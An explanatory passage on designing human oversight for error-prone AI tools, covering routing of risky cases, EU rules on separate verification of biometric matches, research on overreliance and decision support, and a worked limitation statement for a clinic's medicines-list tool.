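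Routing also depends on recognising the risky cases. The tax tool described earlier gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 80 of those errors are among the 160 questions that combine several rules. A bank could use a program to send those 160 questions to an adviser. If the program recognised 90% of them and wrongly picked out 5% of the others, the adviser would receive 186 questions. If she answered them all correctly, 27 of the 100 errors would remain. If the program recognised only half of the combined questions, 59 errors would remain. The bank would have to test the program as carefully as the tool itself, because customers will assume the tool can handle any question it answers.

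Under the European Commission's text of Article 14, a deployer that uses certain systems to identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these areas could lead to someone being detained.

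The word "separately" is important because checkers who share information are more likely to make the same mistakes. If each misses one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 100. But if both look at the same blurred photographs and know that the system reported a match, they will tend to miss the same ones. A second check by someone who has already seen the first person's signature may add very little.

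Restrictions can also cause problems. Staff who find a task blocked may paste a patient's letter into a public chatbot, which the clinic doesn't control and where the patient loses her privacy. People can also click through a required check without reading it. The number of completed checks shows only that people clicked, so the institution should count how many planted or known errors the checkers catch.

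### Supporting the decision instead of recommending an answer

An institution can also change what the tool produces. Most AI systems for professionals recommend a complete answer, and the professional then has to decide whether it is wrong. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Munich, calls this recommendation-centric support. Its weakness is that it relies on people to recognise a bad recommendation they had no part in producing.

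In simple experiments with members of the public, Zhang found that people were especially likely to over-rely on AI when a decision was hard and after they had used the AI repeatedly. One of the papers in the thesis found that explaining which features had influenced the AI reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones, perhaps because people can judge an explanation only if they already know roughly what the answer should be. When a tool's blind spots are also hard for people, explanations would help least even though users need them most.

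The thesis also describes a study with pilots of an alternative to recommendation-centric tools. When an aircraft can't land at its destination because of a storm or a sick passenger, the pilots have to choose another airport. A recommendation-centric tool would rank the airports. The alternative helps the pilots while they are still comparing them. It might point out that the wind at one airport is close to the aircraft's limit, or that another has no hospital nearby.

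Zhang concludes that such support should come in small pieces that pilots can use as needed, with any recommendation coming towards the end. By then the pilots have their own view of the situation and can notice if the recommendation doesn't fit. Explanations should help pilots see how the output relates to what they are trying to do, which matters more to them than how the model works internally.

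For the clinic, this would mean that the doctor writes the new list. The tool could show the letter beside the old list and highlight each medicine, dose and instruction to stop. It would show its own version, with any differences marked, only after the doctor had finished.

This research supports a direction for design but doesn't prove that it works. The work with pilots was largely qualitative, and pilots have long training and strict procedures that many office workers lack. Highlights can also mislead, because if the tool fails to highlight an instruction to stop a drug, the doctor may skip that line, which is the same error of omission as before. A tool that fits how pilots choose airports won't fit how doctors update lists, so a designer has to study each job first. Still, unlike a notice, this approach gives the professional some knowledge of the case before she has to judge the machine's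 answer.

### A limitation statement for one clinic

Suppose the clinic tests its medicines tool on 400 recent discharge letters, and a pharmacist finds 20 wrong lists. Of these, 15 come from the 60 letters in which the hospital stopped one medicine and changed the dose of another. The other five come from the remaining 340 letters. These numbers are invented, but a clinic could collect real ones in a few weeks.

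The risky letters have a coverage of 0.75 and an error ratio of 0.33, which may justify a warning in medicine even though it is below the usual threshold. The clinic could write:

| Part of the statement | What staff read |
|---|---|
| Task | Updating the medicines list from a discharge letter that stops one medicine and changes the dose of another |
| Measured failure rate | The list was wrong for 15 of 60 such letters (25%), compared with 5 of 340 other letters (1.5%) |
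| Version and test date | Version 3.2, tested on this clinic's letters from 14 to 18 September 2026 |
| Required action | Do not save the tool's list. Send it with the letter to the pharmacist, who corrects it and signs it off |
| Person responsible | The lead pharmacist, by name, and a named deputy when she is away |

The statement describes the letter in terms a doctor can check by reading it, without looking at the tool's answer. It gives the number of letters as well as the percentage because 15 out of 60 is a rough measurement, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 37%.

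If the supplier installs version 3.3, the clinic should retest the tool before it changes the rule.

The clinic can choose the required action by comparing the options. Suppose it receives 120 letters of this kind a month, so the tool produces about 30 wrong lists. Checking a list takes five minutes and catches 90% of the errors, while writing one by hand takes ten. Doctors make a mistake in 5% of the lists they write by hand, and the pharmacist in 2%.

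| Measure | Wrong lists left per month | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only, and staff check half of the lists | About 17 | 5 hours |
| Pharmacist has to check every list | 3 | 10 hours |
| Tool blocked, doctors write the lists | 6 | 20 hours |
| Tool blocked, pharmacist writes the lists | About 2 | 20 hours |

The required check looks worthwhile, but that result assumes the pharmacist catches 90% of the errors. If she catches only half because she has already seen the tool's plausible list, 15 remain, and blocking the tool would be far better. Checking beats having doctors write the lists only if she catches more than 80%. The clinic can measure her catch rate by giving her old letters with known errors, mixed with correct ones. If she does badly, she could write her own list before seeing the tool's, as in the aviation approach, though that would take more time.

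None of the four measures affects the other 680 letters the clinic receives each month, in which about ten lists will be wrong. The clinic could check a random sample of these to catch errors and to find out whether a new weakness has appeared.

The software should enforce the rule where it can. If it blocks saving a list of this kind until the pharmacist has signed it, a tired doctor doesn't have to remember the statement. The pharmacist needs the ten hours in her timetable and the authority to switch the tool off for these letters, because without them she would be blamed for errors she had little means of preventing.

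Patients need a shorter message, such as "We use software to update your medicines after a hospital stay. If your list includes something the hospital told you to stop, call us before you take it." A patient can't do much with the failure rate, so the message leaves it out and describes the kind of mistake she is best placed to notice.
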